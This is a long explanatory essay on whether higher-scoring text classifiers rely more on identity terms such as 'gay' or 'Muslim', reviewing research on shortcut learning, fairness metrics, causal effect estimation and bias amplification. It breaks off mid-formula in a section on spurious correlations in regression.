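# Do more accurate language classifiers rely more on protected attributes? The argument, the evidence and the tests

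## The claim and the background it needs

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, such as toxic and harmless comments or positive and negative reviews. Websites use toxicity classifiers to find abusive posts, but these classifiers sometimes flag a harmless post because of a single word. *NLPGuard* (Greco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that a widely used classifier assigned a toxicity probability of 0.88 to "This city is incredibly modern! If you are gay, you are not judged." It gave 0.62 to a sentence in favour of a gay marriage bill and 0.53 to a cheerful remark about a city with many black people. The words "gay", "homosexual" and "black" raised the scores, and the classifier labelled all three texts toxic.

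This classifier does well by the usual measure, with an AUC of 98.6% averaged over six kinds of toxicity. (AUC is the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen toxic text as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one; 50% is guessing.) So a classifier can score well and still react crudely to the word "gay". A stronger claim is that the classifiers with the best scores react to such words more than weaker classifiers do, and give the words more weight than they deserve. If that were true, choosing a classifier by its score would tend to pick the wrong one.

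### Protected attributes in text

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which decisions should not depend. The UK's Equality Act 2010 lists nine: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. In a spreadsheet of job applicants, sex may have its own column, which a developer can delete. In running text, the words themselves convey the attribute, so there is no column to delete.

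An identity term is a word or name that signals a protected attribute, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Lakisha". A proxy reveals the attribute without naming it, as "headscarf" does for religion. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that words such as "israeli" and "mentally" contributed to harmless texts being flagged, although neither word names a religion or a disability. Dialect can also act as a proxy, and some of the harmless texts that the services flagged were in African American English. Unlike the other cases, dialect gives information about the writer, whereas "gay" in a comment usually indicates only the topic.

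Reliance, then, is how much a classifier's output depends on an identity term or proxy when everything else in the text stays the same.

### Fine-tuning, and the test that ranks models

A fine-tuned classifier starts as a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned general patterns of language from a very large body of text. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the most common in this literature. It learned largely by predicting words hidden from it. To fine-tune such a network into a toxicity classifier, developers add a small output layer and train it further on comments that people have labelled toxic or harmless. The classifier in the opening example is a BERT model fine-tuned on roughly 160,000 Wikipedia comments.

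The second stage is a search for the function $f$ with the lowest average error on the labelled examples:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a comment, $y_i$ is its label, $n$ is the number of comments, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the classifier's score moves away from the label. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss. The formula does not distinguish a word that makes a comment toxic from a word that merely tends to appear in toxic comments, since relying on either lowers the loss.

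Developers then need to know how well the classifier does on comments outside the training set. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard practice, which is to split the available data at random and keep one part for testing. This is a same-distribution test, because the test comments come from the same source as the training comments and contain the same correlations. Leaderboards rank models by their scores on such tests.

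They also guide the choice among variants of one model. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Park, Shin and Fung (2018) chose the classifier settings that gave the highest AUC on validation data from the original source. This is ordinary practice, and "over-optimised" in this debate means tuned and selected in this way for a benchmark score. Overfitting in the strict sense is different. An overfitted classifier does well on its training texts and badly on the test set, so the problem shows up in its test score.

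### Why the usual test misses a shortcut

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the data even though the feature is not a reason for the label. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses such a link and fails when the link changes. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which a network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify by position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing when the shapes moved. Rules based on shape and on position give the same answers on test data from the same distribution as the training data, so such a test cannot show which rule the network learned.

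The same thing happens with identity terms. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that in its training data of Wikipedia comments, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. The test set held 31,866 comments, 9.6% of them toxic. If the word is as common there as in the training data, about 160 test comments contain it, and about 90 of those are toxic. A rule that flags every comment containing "gay" is therefore right more often than wrong. A classifier that ignored the word and had no better evidence would be less accurate.

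The problem is worse because harmless comments containing "gay" are rare, with fewer than 70 by the same figures. A classifier could flag every one of them and lose about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, which would hardly show on a leaderboard.

Dixon and colleagues tested how well the usual score reveals this bias. They trained one network on the original comments and another on the same comments plus 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance the identity terms. The two performed almost equally well on the ordinary test set, with AUCs of 0.960 for the original network and 0.959 for the rebalanced one. The team then built a second test set of 77,000 short phrases, half of them toxic, by inserting many identity terms into the same templates. On that set the rebalanced network did better, scoring 0.960 against 0.952 for the original. These were older convolutional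 networks, not fine-tuned language models, but the argument does not depend on the architecture. Park and colleagues, studying data on which a classifier had labelled "You are a good woman" sexist, also conclude that the test set cannot reveal the bias because it follows the same biased distribution as the training set.

In the clearest demonstrations with fine-tuned models, researchers plant a shortcut in the training data and then reverse it in a test set. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) inserted the word "honestly" into short texts that a BERT model had to sort by emotion. The word was added to none of the neutral texts, to all of the excited ones, and at rates in between for amusement and joy. The fine-tuned model scored 91.4% on a test set with the same pattern and 20.3% on one with the pattern reversed. The planted link was far stronger than most links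 involving identity terms in real data, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about toxicity classifiers in use. But it does show that a classifier can score above 90% after learning very little of its task.

A same-distribution test can give a higher score to a model that uses a shortcut than to one that doesn't. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, which takes training data in separate batches and penalises the model for using any feature whose link to the label varies between them. In all nine set-ups with artificial shortcuts, ordinary training scored higher on the same-distribution test, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points. After the team reversed the shortcuts, it scored lower in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points.

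They also used real biographies to test a shortcut based on gender, a protected attribute. The model had to tell a typically male profession from a typically female one. They sampled the training biographies so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one batch and 80% in the other. When they reversed the stereotype at test time, ordinary training averaged 43.35% accuracy and the alternative averaged 78.78%. Both methods trained only a final layer on top of a frozen language model, so the results may not carry over to full fine-tuning, which changes the whole network.

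### Measuring unequal errors

A classifier's average accuracy can hide much lower accuracy on some groups. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments, a large collection of online comments labelled for toxicity and for the identities they mention. Average accuracy was 92.59%. They then divided the test comments into 16 groups by pairing each of eight identities with the toxic or harmless label. Accuracy in the worst group was 58.97%.

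Two standard measures describe such differences. Let $Y$ be the true label, with 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless, let $\hat{Y}$ be the classifier's verdict, and let $A$ be the group that a text mentions. The false-positive rate for group $a$ is the share of its harmless texts that the classifier flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of its toxic texts that the classifier flags:

$$\mathrm{FPR}_a = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a,\ Y=0) \qquad \mathrm{TPR}_a = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a,\ Y=1)$$

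The false-positive gap is the distance between the highest and lowest false-positive rates:

$$\text{false-positive gap} = \max_a \mathrm{FPR}_a - \min_a \mathrm{FPR}_a$$

The equalised odds difference also takes in the toxic texts that the classifier misses. Fairlearn, a software library for measuring fairness, computes it as the larger of two gaps:

$$\text{equalised odds difference} = \max\Big(\max_a \mathrm{TPR}_a - \min_a \mathrm{TPR}_a,\ \ \max_a \mathrm{FPR}_a - \min_a \mathrm{FPR}_a\Big)$$

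The name comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which defines equalised odds as both rates being the same for every group, meaning a difference of 0.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 comments. Of these, 100 mention gay people (50 toxic, 50 harmless) and 900 do not (100 toxic, 800 harmless). Two invented classifiers, P and Q, give these results:

| | Classifier P | Classifier Q |
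|---|---|---|
| Harmless, mentions gay people: flagged | 15 of 50 (30%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Harmless, other: flagged | 40 of 800 (5%) | 56 of 800 (7%) |
| Toxic, mentions gay people: flagged | 45 of 50 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Toxic, other: flagged | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Accuracy | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| False-positive gap | 25 points | 1 point |
| Equalised odds difference | 25 points | 10 points |

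P ranks first on a leaderboard. Yet P wrongly flags harmless comments about gay people six times as often as other harmless comments, while Q wrongly flags the two kinds at almost the same rate. Q's equalised odds difference is still 10 points because Q, like P, catches a larger share of the toxic comments that mention gay people than of other toxic comments.

Published figures are not always comparable. Dixon and colleagues add up the distance between each identity term's false-positive rate and the overall rate, so their total grows with the number of terms and can't be compared directly with a gap between two groups. More fundamentally, a gap in error rates is only indirect evidence of reliance. Hartmann and colleagues point out that inferring bias from error rates assumes that the labels are right and that the texts about each group are equally hard to classify. If comments about one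 religion include more borderline cases, a classifier will make more mistakes on them even if it ignores the religion's name.

Under equalised odds, a classifier that makes no mistakes has no gap between groups, so accuracy and equal treatment can conflict only in classifiers that still make errors. The dispute is over how the remaining errors are distributed between groups as the total shrinks.

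### Three versions of the claim

People who say that accurate classifiers lean on protected attributes may mean any of three things:

- (a) Top-scoring models rely on identity terms at all.
- (b) Top-scoring models rely on identity terms more than weaker models do.
- (c) Optimising for accuracy causes the reliance to grow.

Version (a) has the most support, and it needs only one good model and a way to test it. Greco and colleagues linked 93 of the 400 words that pushed their classifier most strongly towards "toxic" to protected attributes. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports that the models it examined gave inflated toxicity scores to harmless comments about identity, in real comments as well as invented phrases. Still, (a) has to be checked for each model and each feature, because a classifier may not use a correlation that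 exists in the data. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, Ravuru and Srivastava found a word pattern that multiplied the odds of a particular label by ten, but neither of the two models they fine-tuned relied on it.

Version (b) is a comparison, so it needs several models, with an accuracy score and a measure of reliance for each. It can be false while (a) is true. The audit that Hartmann and colleagues ran in 2024 comes close to such a case. All five moderation services relied on identity terms. Amazon's and OpenAI's were the most accurate overall, and Google's general text service was the least accurate. But when the team changed only the identity term in a text, OpenAI's service appeared the least biased of the five, while Amazon's showed the strongest bias, against Muslims and Jews in harmless texts. Five services are too few to settle (b), and their makers disclose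 little about the underlying models, but the results are enough to show that (b) does not follow from (a).

Version (c) is a causal claim, so a ranking of finished models cannot establish it. The models at the top of a leaderboard usually differ from those at the bottom in size, pretraining text and training data. If the stronger models were pretrained on more text full of stereotypes, (b) could be true and (c) false. It is also possible for (c) to be true and (b) false, because tuning for accuracy might raise any given model's reliance on identity terms while better pretraining lowers it by more, so that the best models rely on them less. Testing (c) requires holding the model and data fixed and changing only the training objective. Grunenwald and colleagues did roughly that and found that training for accuracy alone produced heavier reliance, though on shortcuts they had planted or strengthened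 themselves.

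## When a protected attribute gets too much weight

Judging whether a classifier gives identity terms too much weight requires a standard for how much weight is appropriate. Two standards are in use, and a classifier can meet one but not the other.

### The effect a term should have, the effect in the data and the effect learned

Take a single identity term in a toxicity task, and the annotators who label the training comments. Three quantities matter:

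- The justified effect is how much adding the term should change the chance that a comment is toxic, given what "toxic" is supposed to mean.
- The adjusted association is how much more often annotators call a comment toxic when it contains the term, comparing comments that are otherwise alike.
- The learned effect is the classifier's reliance on the term, measured here by adding the term to a comment.

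All three are convenient to state in log-odds. If a comment has probability $p$ of being toxic, its log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so 50% is 0 and 10% is about −2.2. An effect of a given size in log-odds multiplies the odds by the same factor, whatever the comment's starting probability.

Suppose the justified effect is 0, the adjusted association is 0.5 and the learned effect is 1.2. For a comment that would have a 10% chance of being toxic without the term, these invented figures give:

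| | Change in log-odds | Probability of "toxic" with the term added |
|---|---|---|
| Justified effect | 0 | 10% |
| Adjusted association | 0.5 | 15.5% |
| Learned effect | 1.2 | 27% |

The model's weight on the term is 0.7 higher than the term's effect in the data and 1.2 higher than the justified effect. Of that 1.2, 0.5 comes from the labels, because the annotators were more willing to call a comment toxic when it contained the term. Training added the other 0.7.

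The 0.7 is an error even by the standard of the training labels, so removing it should improve predictions on a test set from the same distribution. Leino and colleagues mean this kind of excess over what the data support when they write about overestimated coefficients in linear classifiers. The 0.5 helps the model predict the mistaken labels, so removing it will tend to lower the test score. A user whose harmless post is removed still has reason to object to the whole 1.2.

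### Estimating what the data support

A tester can easily measure the learned effect by running each comment through the classifier with and without the term and averaging the difference. The adjusted association is harder to measure, because annotators almost never label the same comment in both forms. The tester can't instead use the percentage of comments with the term that are toxic, because those comments may also contain more insults.

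Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, estimate it by correcting the learned effect. Let $T_i$ be 1 if text $i$ contains the term and 0 if not, let $X_i$ be the rest of the text, let $Y_i$ be the annotators' label, and let $g$ be the classifier's predicted probability. Then:

$$\text{learned effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[g(X_i,1)-g(X_i,0)\big]$$

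$$\text{estimated effect} = \text{learned effect} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha(X_i,T_i)\,\big[Y_i-g(X_i,T_i)\big]$$

The added sum averages the classifier's errors with weights $\alpha$. The weight is positive for texts that contain the term and negative for texts that do not, and its magnitude is large when the term's presence or absence is surprising given the other words. For the word "kill", a comment full of other violent language got a weight of 1.69, while one whose other words were less violent got 6.13. If a classifier scores harmless comments containing the term too high, the errors on those comments are negative, and the correction lowers the estimate.

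To test the method against a known answer, Bansal and Sharma added an artificial word to comments and set its effect on the label themselves. In one setting, the true effect was 50 percentage points, and only 5% of comments broke the pattern linking the word to the surrounding text. With BERT, the corrected estimate was off by 1.5 points, compared with 17.4 for the uncorrected learned effect and 31.4 for an older correction method.

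They then tested existing words. After they removed some examples from toxicity data to strengthen the link between "kill" and toxicity, BERT learned an effect of 18.5 points for the word, compared with an estimated effect of 15.8. In film reviews, BERT learned an effect of 71.9 points for a high numerical rating in the text, compared with an estimated 52.5. By these estimates, BERT gave both features more weight than the data supported. But the older correction method estimated the effect of "kill" at 36.3 points, which would mean that BERT gave the word too little weight. The artificial test favours the newer method, but the true effect in the real comments is unknown.

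These results bear on version (a) only by analogy, since neither feature is an identity term, and they can't settle (b). Bansal and Sharma also tested DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. Its excess was larger than BERT's for "kill" (3.9 points against 2.7) and smaller for ratings (about 11 against 19). But the two models' accuracies were within half a point of each other on both datasets, which is too close for a useful comparison between a more accurate model and a less accurate one.

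For identity terms, Bansal and Sharma published the estimated effect on the labels but not the effect that classifiers learned. In CivilComments, "gay" raised the chance of a toxic label by 22.3 points and "black" by 12.9, compared with 14.6 for "racist" and 5.8 for "hate". The word "guys" shows why the adjustment matters, since 58% of the comments containing it were toxic but its estimated effect was 0.1 points. Bansal and Sharma take the figures for "gay" and "black" as a sign of annotator bias because these words should have no effect on toxicity. By that standard, a classifier that added 22 points for "gay" would match the data, but all 22 points would be unjustified.

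(These effects are averages in probability and do not convert into a single figure in log-odds. A rise of 22 points is about 0.9 in log-odds for a comment that starts at 40%, and about 1.9 for one that starts at 5%.)

The estimates assume a causal model in which the writer's intent shapes both the term and the rest of the text, and annotators judge from the text alone. They also assume overlap, which means that the term has some chance of being present and some chance of being absent, whatever the rest of the text. The method also needs edited texts that make sense. Bansal and Sharma kept to single words for this reason, but even a one-word swap can change what a text means.

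Another difficulty is that an estimator works from a numerical summary of the rest of the text, and every summary leaves something out. If the summary omits sarcasm, and sarcasm often accompanies the term, the term's estimated effect will include the effect of the sarcasm. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) derives a limit on the resulting error. The limit is higher when the summary predicts the outcome poorly and when the weights are more extreme. A richer summary predicts the outcome better, but it also makes it easier to infer whether the term was present, which makes the weights more extreme. For instance, if the summary shows that a comment is about a Pride march, the comment very probably contains "gay" or a closely related word.

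*Text-Transport* (2023) avoids the problem by measuring a feature's effect together with that of whatever normally accompanies it. Its example is optimism, which nearly always appears with positive emotion, so the effect of optimism alone is hard to interpret. This approach suits studies of how readers react to texts, but it would not work here, because attributing the effect of the surrounding insults to "gay" is the mistake at issue. The adjusted association is therefore a reliable benchmark only for terms that appear in varied contexts.

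### Which correlations are spurious

The justified effect depends on the task, so no estimator can supply it. Theories of spurious correlation can be read as attempts to find a general rule for the justified effect.

Outside machine learning, a correlation between two things is usually called spurious if neither causes the other and the link comes from chance or a common cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found only 12 that used a causal definition. More often, researchers called a correlation spurious because it would not generalise to new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), could do harm (80) or was not something a human would use (53). If next year's annotators have the same habits as this year's, the link between "gay" and the toxic label will generalise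 to new data, so it would not count as spurious under the first of these criteria, even though it harms the people whose posts are removed.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a much stricter rule. They argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. The word "amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and judges the whole sentence. Formally, if $x_i$ marks the presence of word $i$ and there are two labels, a proper test of understanding has

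$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every word } i.$$

Real datasets fall short of this, and Gardner and colleagues model the reason as selective rejection. Imagine someone collecting reviews from a perfectly balanced source who, on meeting "amazing" in a negative review, throws the review away with probability $r$ and draws another. In the resulting dataset the chance that a review with "amazing" is positive is

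$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

With $r = 0.5$ this is 67%. Collecting more reviews in the same way leaves the figure at 67% and only makes the skew easier to detect. Their test for it is

$$z = \frac{\hat{p}-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed share of one label among the $n$ occurrences of a word, and $p_0$ is the share expected without bias. A word with a 55% share, against an expected 50%, has a $z$ of 1 after 100 occurrences, which is unremarkable, and of 10 after 10,000.

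The test picked out ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "near" in a large dataset of sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from or contradicts the other. Gardner and colleagues then gave single words as input to a model fine-tuned on that dataset. The model's probability for a class was 8 to 15 points higher for the words most strongly linked to that class than for those least linked to it. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

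This rule treats "gay" and "idiot" as equally spurious signs of toxicity. It is correct that neither word alone proves a comment toxic, since a comment can quote an insult to object to it. But a moderator wants a classifier to give much more weight to "idiot" than to "gay", and the rule provides no basis for doing so. Gardner and colleagues grant that relying on "amazing" is useful if the goal is to classify reviews accurately. Their standard is meant for testing whether a machine understands language, which is not the goal of a moderation service.

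Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing every word can leave spurious correlations in place and remove useful ones. In their toy dataset, the reviews "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so every word is balanced, yet a model can memorise the four pairs and then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing pairs of words as well only moves the problem to longer phrases, and a dataset balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest text leaves a model nothing to learn. They also think some correlations are worth keeping, because readers need default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive gifts, when the context doesn't indicate otherwise. That argument doesn't carry over easily to identity terms, because critics of these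 classifiers object to the default assumption that comments about gay people are toxic.

### Correlation without cause, and cause without correlation

A reply by Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, comes closer to what a moderator needs. Eisenstein builds a toy grammar whose sentences have three parts: a subject such as "the pizza", a linking phrase such as "was" or "was not", and a description such as "delicious" or "too greasy". In the accompanying causal model, only the linking phrase and the description determine whether the sentence is positive. The grammar pairs subjects with sentiments at these rates:

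| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | $(1+\alpha)/4$ | $(1-\alpha)/4$ |
| Sushi | $(1-\alpha)/4$ | $(1+\alpha)/4$ |

This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the weights above. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, then 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. The word "pizza" is informative, but replacing it with "sushi" never changes the right label. Eisenstein considers this the dangerous combination, because the sushi may be better in another town, which would reverse the link between the word and the label.

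A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose that half of all positive sentences and half of all negative ones contain a negation. Then "not" doesn't predict the label by itself, and neither does "delicious", since "was delicious" and "was not delicious" are equally common. Both words satisfy Gardner and colleagues' rule, but changing either one flips the label. Eisenstein concludes that correlation with the label is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be spurious, and that identifying spurious features requires knowledge of the task.

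"Pizza" has a raw correlation with the label, but its adjusted association and its justified effect are both zero, so any learned effect would be too large by either standard. If annotators ignored the word "gay" and judged only the rest of the comment, the choice of standard would not matter for that word either. But Bansal and Sharma's 22 points suggest that annotators react to the word itself, so that it has a causal effect on the label they record but not on the label the comment deserves. A causal analysis of the recorded labels would show that this effect is real, and someone would still have to judge that it is unjustified.

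### Relevant but not enough

"Pizza" and "not" differ in a way that Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make precise with two probabilities. Let $Y_{T=0}$ be the label a text would have if something else replaced the feature, and $Y_{T=1}$ the label it would have with the feature put in:

$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y_{T=0} \neq y \mid T=1,\ Y=y\big) \qquad \mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y_{T=1} = y \mid T=0,\ Y \neq y\big)$$

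PN, the probability of necessity, is the chance that a text with the feature and label $y$ would lose that label if the feature were removed. PS, the probability of sufficiency, is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would change its label to $y$. A director's name in a film review has low PN and low PS, and Joshi and colleagues call such a feature irrelevant. A negation is often necessary for the label but seldom sufficient. Researchers have called both kinds of feature "spurious", although a good model should ignore the director's name but needs the negation.

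In their experiments, they tried to remove a model's reliance on each kind of feature by erasing information about it from the model's internal representation. The model judged whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy hardly changed when they erased a planted "!!", but accuracy on the hardest examples fell sharply when they erased the overlap in wording between the two sentences, which is necessary in the sense above.

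Hate speech is usually defined as abuse aimed at a protected group. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, compare "I hate women" with "I hate oranges". A good hate-speech classifier flags only the first, so its output has to depend on the word "women". It must also not flag harmless sentences about women. The identity term should therefore be high in necessity and low in sufficiency.

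Balkır and colleagues measured how necessary and how sufficient identity terms were for the predictions of six fine-tuned BERT classifiers. They had a language model rewrite parts of openly hateful test sentences. Necessity was the share of rewrites in which replacing the identity term changed the prediction. Sufficiency was the share in which the prediction stayed the same when the term was kept and other words were replaced. Three classifiers were trained on labels for hate and three on labels for abuse in general, which needs no protected target. As expected, identity terms were more necessary to the hate classifiers in five of six comparisons.

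The classifiers failed on sufficiency. In one trained on tweets labelled for hate, "women" had a sufficiency of 0.29 and "Muslims" 0.81. It flagged 2% of neutral or friendly sentences about women and 78% of those about Muslims. Another, trained on Reddit comments, had necessity scores above 0.95 for both groups and almost never mistook abuse of unprotected targets for hate speech, as its task requires. But it also flagged 82% of the neutral or friendly sentences about Muslims. A single score for reliance would not have separated this fault from the classifier's correct handling of unprotected targets.

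This is good evidence for version (a), though it comes from short template sentences. It isn't evidence for or against (b), because Balkır and colleagues did not compare these scores with the classifiers' accuracy. It also refines the idea of a justified effect. A hate-speech classifier's verdict should depend on whether the target is a protected group but, on most definitions of hate speech, not on which protected group it is. For example, replacing "Muslims" with "oranges" in a hateful sentence should change the verdict, but replacing it with "Christians" should not.

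Some people would dispute even that. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one, because it repeats a stereotype. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models they reviewed, 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. Their benchmark contains questions in which the group sometimes matters and sometimes doesn't, and separates descriptive questions from normative ones. Anyone can look up the answer to a descriptive question, such as whether the US military draft has applied to women. Whether an insult is worse when aimed at one group than at another is a normative question, and a moderation team could reasonably reject the benchmark's answer. The facts or the law therefore determine the justified effect in descriptive tasks, while the developer has to choose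 and defend it in normative ones.

Treating every group the same can also be a shortcut. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on the normative questions and suggests that models fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Having each model decide whether the group was relevant before answering gave the best score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. These were general language models answering multiple-choice questions, so the result is weak evidence about fine-tuned classifiers. It still makes sense to judge a classifier in that order, because nobody can interpret a measured reliance on a group until someone has decided whether the group should count.

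In many tasks, a classifier should not rely on protected attributes at all, even if doing so would better match the annotators' labels. A film review is no more negative because the director is a woman, and a friendly comment is no more toxic because it mentions gay people. A hate-speech classifier needs a different standard, because with zero reliance it would have to treat "I hate women" and "I hate oranges" alike. Such a classifier gives a protected attribute too much weight if an identity term alone makes it label a text hateful, or if one group's name does so more readily than another's.

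## Why optimising for accuracy can raise the weight, and why it can lower it

Suppose 80% of comments are clear, and a toxicity classifier labels 95% of those correctly. The other 20% are unclear, perhaps because they depend on sarcasm, so the classifier guesses and is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is 86%. Now suppose the presence or absence of an identity term matches the label on 70% of the unclear comments. If the classifier uses this cue for those comments, its accuracy rises to 90%. On a forum where the correlation runs the other way, the cue is right only 30% of the time and accuracy falls to 82%, below the 86% it would get by guessing on the unclear comments.

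A better reader might find only 5% of the comments unclear. If $u$ is the unclear share and $q$ is how often the classifier is right on unclear comments, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.95(1-u) + qu$$

| | 20% unclear | 5% unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses on unclear comments | 86% | 92.75% |
| Follows the cue, which is right 70% of the time | 90% | 93.75% |
| Follows the cue after the correlation reverses | 82% | 91.75% |

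Using the cue gains the weaker reader 4 points and the better reader 1 point. Optimising for accuracy therefore means using the cue for both readers, which supports version (c) of the claim, that optimising causes more reliance. But the better reader is more accurate and uses the cue on fewer comments, which is the opposite of version (b), that the top models rely more on identity terms.

The example is simplified, because real classifiers combine all the evidence in every text instead of using the cue only for hard cases. The cue may also work unusually well on the comments that remain unclear to a good reader. If it were right 90% of the time on that last 5%, it would add 2 points of accuracy instead of 1.

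Even so, the example shows how predictions can become more skewed than the labels. The cue matches the label on 70% of the unclear comments, but a classifier is most accurate if it follows the cue on all of them. If it followed the cue on a random 70% and did the opposite on the rest, it would be right on only 58%.

### Overestimated weak features

Predictions that are more skewed than the labels are an example of bias amplification. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, define it for a classifier $h$ that assigns each case to class 0 or class 1:

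$$B(h) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,h(x) - y\,]$$

If half of all cases belong to class 1 and the classifier assigns 60% of cases to it, the bias amplification is 10 percentage points. This definition compares classes rather than groups of people, so a toxicity classifier that flags too many comments amplifies bias in this sense regardless of whom the comments mention. Protected attributes are involved only if identity terms are among the features that cause the excess.

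Leino and colleagues trace the excess to two sources, one of which is unavoidable. They assume that each feature follows a normal distribution within each class, and that the features are independent of one another once the class is known. Let $p$ be the share of cases in class 1, and let $D$ be the distance between the centres of the two classes, measured in standard deviations. The most accurate possible classifier $h^*$ is then a weighted sum of the features with a cut-off, and its bias amplification is

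$$B(h^*) = 1 - p - (1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\beta + \tfrac{D}{2}\right) - p\,\Phi\!\left(\beta - \tfrac{D}{2}\right), \qquad \beta = -\frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With equal classes this is zero. With $p = 0.75$ and $D = 0.5$, the features reveal little, and the classifier puts about 99% of cases in class 1 although only 75% belong there. Its accuracy is about 75%, and any classifier with less skewed predictions would do worse. This is the same effect as following the cue on every unclear comment.

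The other source is a fault of training. To isolate it, Leino and colleagues generated data with equal classes, so that the best classifier had no bias amplification. Each class had one strong feature pointing towards it. There were also many weak features, all pointing towards class 1. A weak feature differs between the classes by as much as a strong one on average, but it is noisier. The ideal weight on feature $j$ is

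$$w_j = \frac{\mu_{1j} - \mu_{0j}}{\sigma_j^2}$$

where $\mu_{1j}$ and $\mu_{0j}$ are its averages in the two classes and $\sigma_j^2$ is its variance. If the averages differ by 1, a feature with variance 1 should get a weight of 1, and a feature with variance 10 should get 0.1.

Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains nearly all neural networks, gave the weak features too much weight. The arithmetic of its first step suggests why. When all weights start at zero and the classes are equal in size, the first step changes each weight in proportion to the difference between that feature's class averages. That difference is the same for strong and weak features, so their weights change equally, even though the weak features are noisier. Later steps have to reduce the weights on the weak features. Because all the weak features point towards class 1, their excess weights add up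 and push too many cases into that class.

In simulations with 100, 500 and 1,000 training examples, the bias grew with the number of weak features. As the training set grew, the bias shrank and the weights on those features moved towards their ideal values. The bias also depended on the training procedure. Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small sample of the data, produced it with every loss function tested, while other procedures produced less of it or almost none.

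This result counts against version (c), because this mechanism implies that a developer who raises the score by collecting more data or training more fully should also reduce the overestimation. But the overestimation for an identity term probably depends on how many training texts contain that term. A word that occurs in 0.5% of comments appears in only 500 comments in a set of 100,000, so the overestimation could persist for rare terms even in a large dataset.

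Leino and colleagues also tested whether removing the excess harms accuracy. They kept only the most influential features in each direction and set the other weights to zero. In a network that predicted whether people had rated a face attractive, bias amplification fell from 7.7% to 0.2%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 79.6% to 79.9%. In the only text task, which was to tell messages about PCs from messages about Macs, bias amplification fell only from 1.6% to 1.4%, and accuracy fell from 89.0% to 88.0%. The evidence that the excess can be removed without harming accuracy therefore comes mainly from images and biomedical data, and none of it concerns identity terms.

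### Tuning a model for its test score

Theory also gives some support to version (c). Developers often penalise large weights during training, which makes a model less sensitive to noise in the training data. They choose the penalty's strength by the model's score on held-out data from the same source. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) shows that choosing the strength this way can increase reliance on a spurious feature.

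They study linear regression, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. Each input has a core part $x$, which determines the label $y$ apart from random noise, and a spurious part $s$, which is only correlated with the core part. To measure reliance, they replace the core part with one from an unrelated example, $\tilde{x}$, and check whether the prediction still varies with the original label:

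$$C = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde{x}, s),\, y\big)$$

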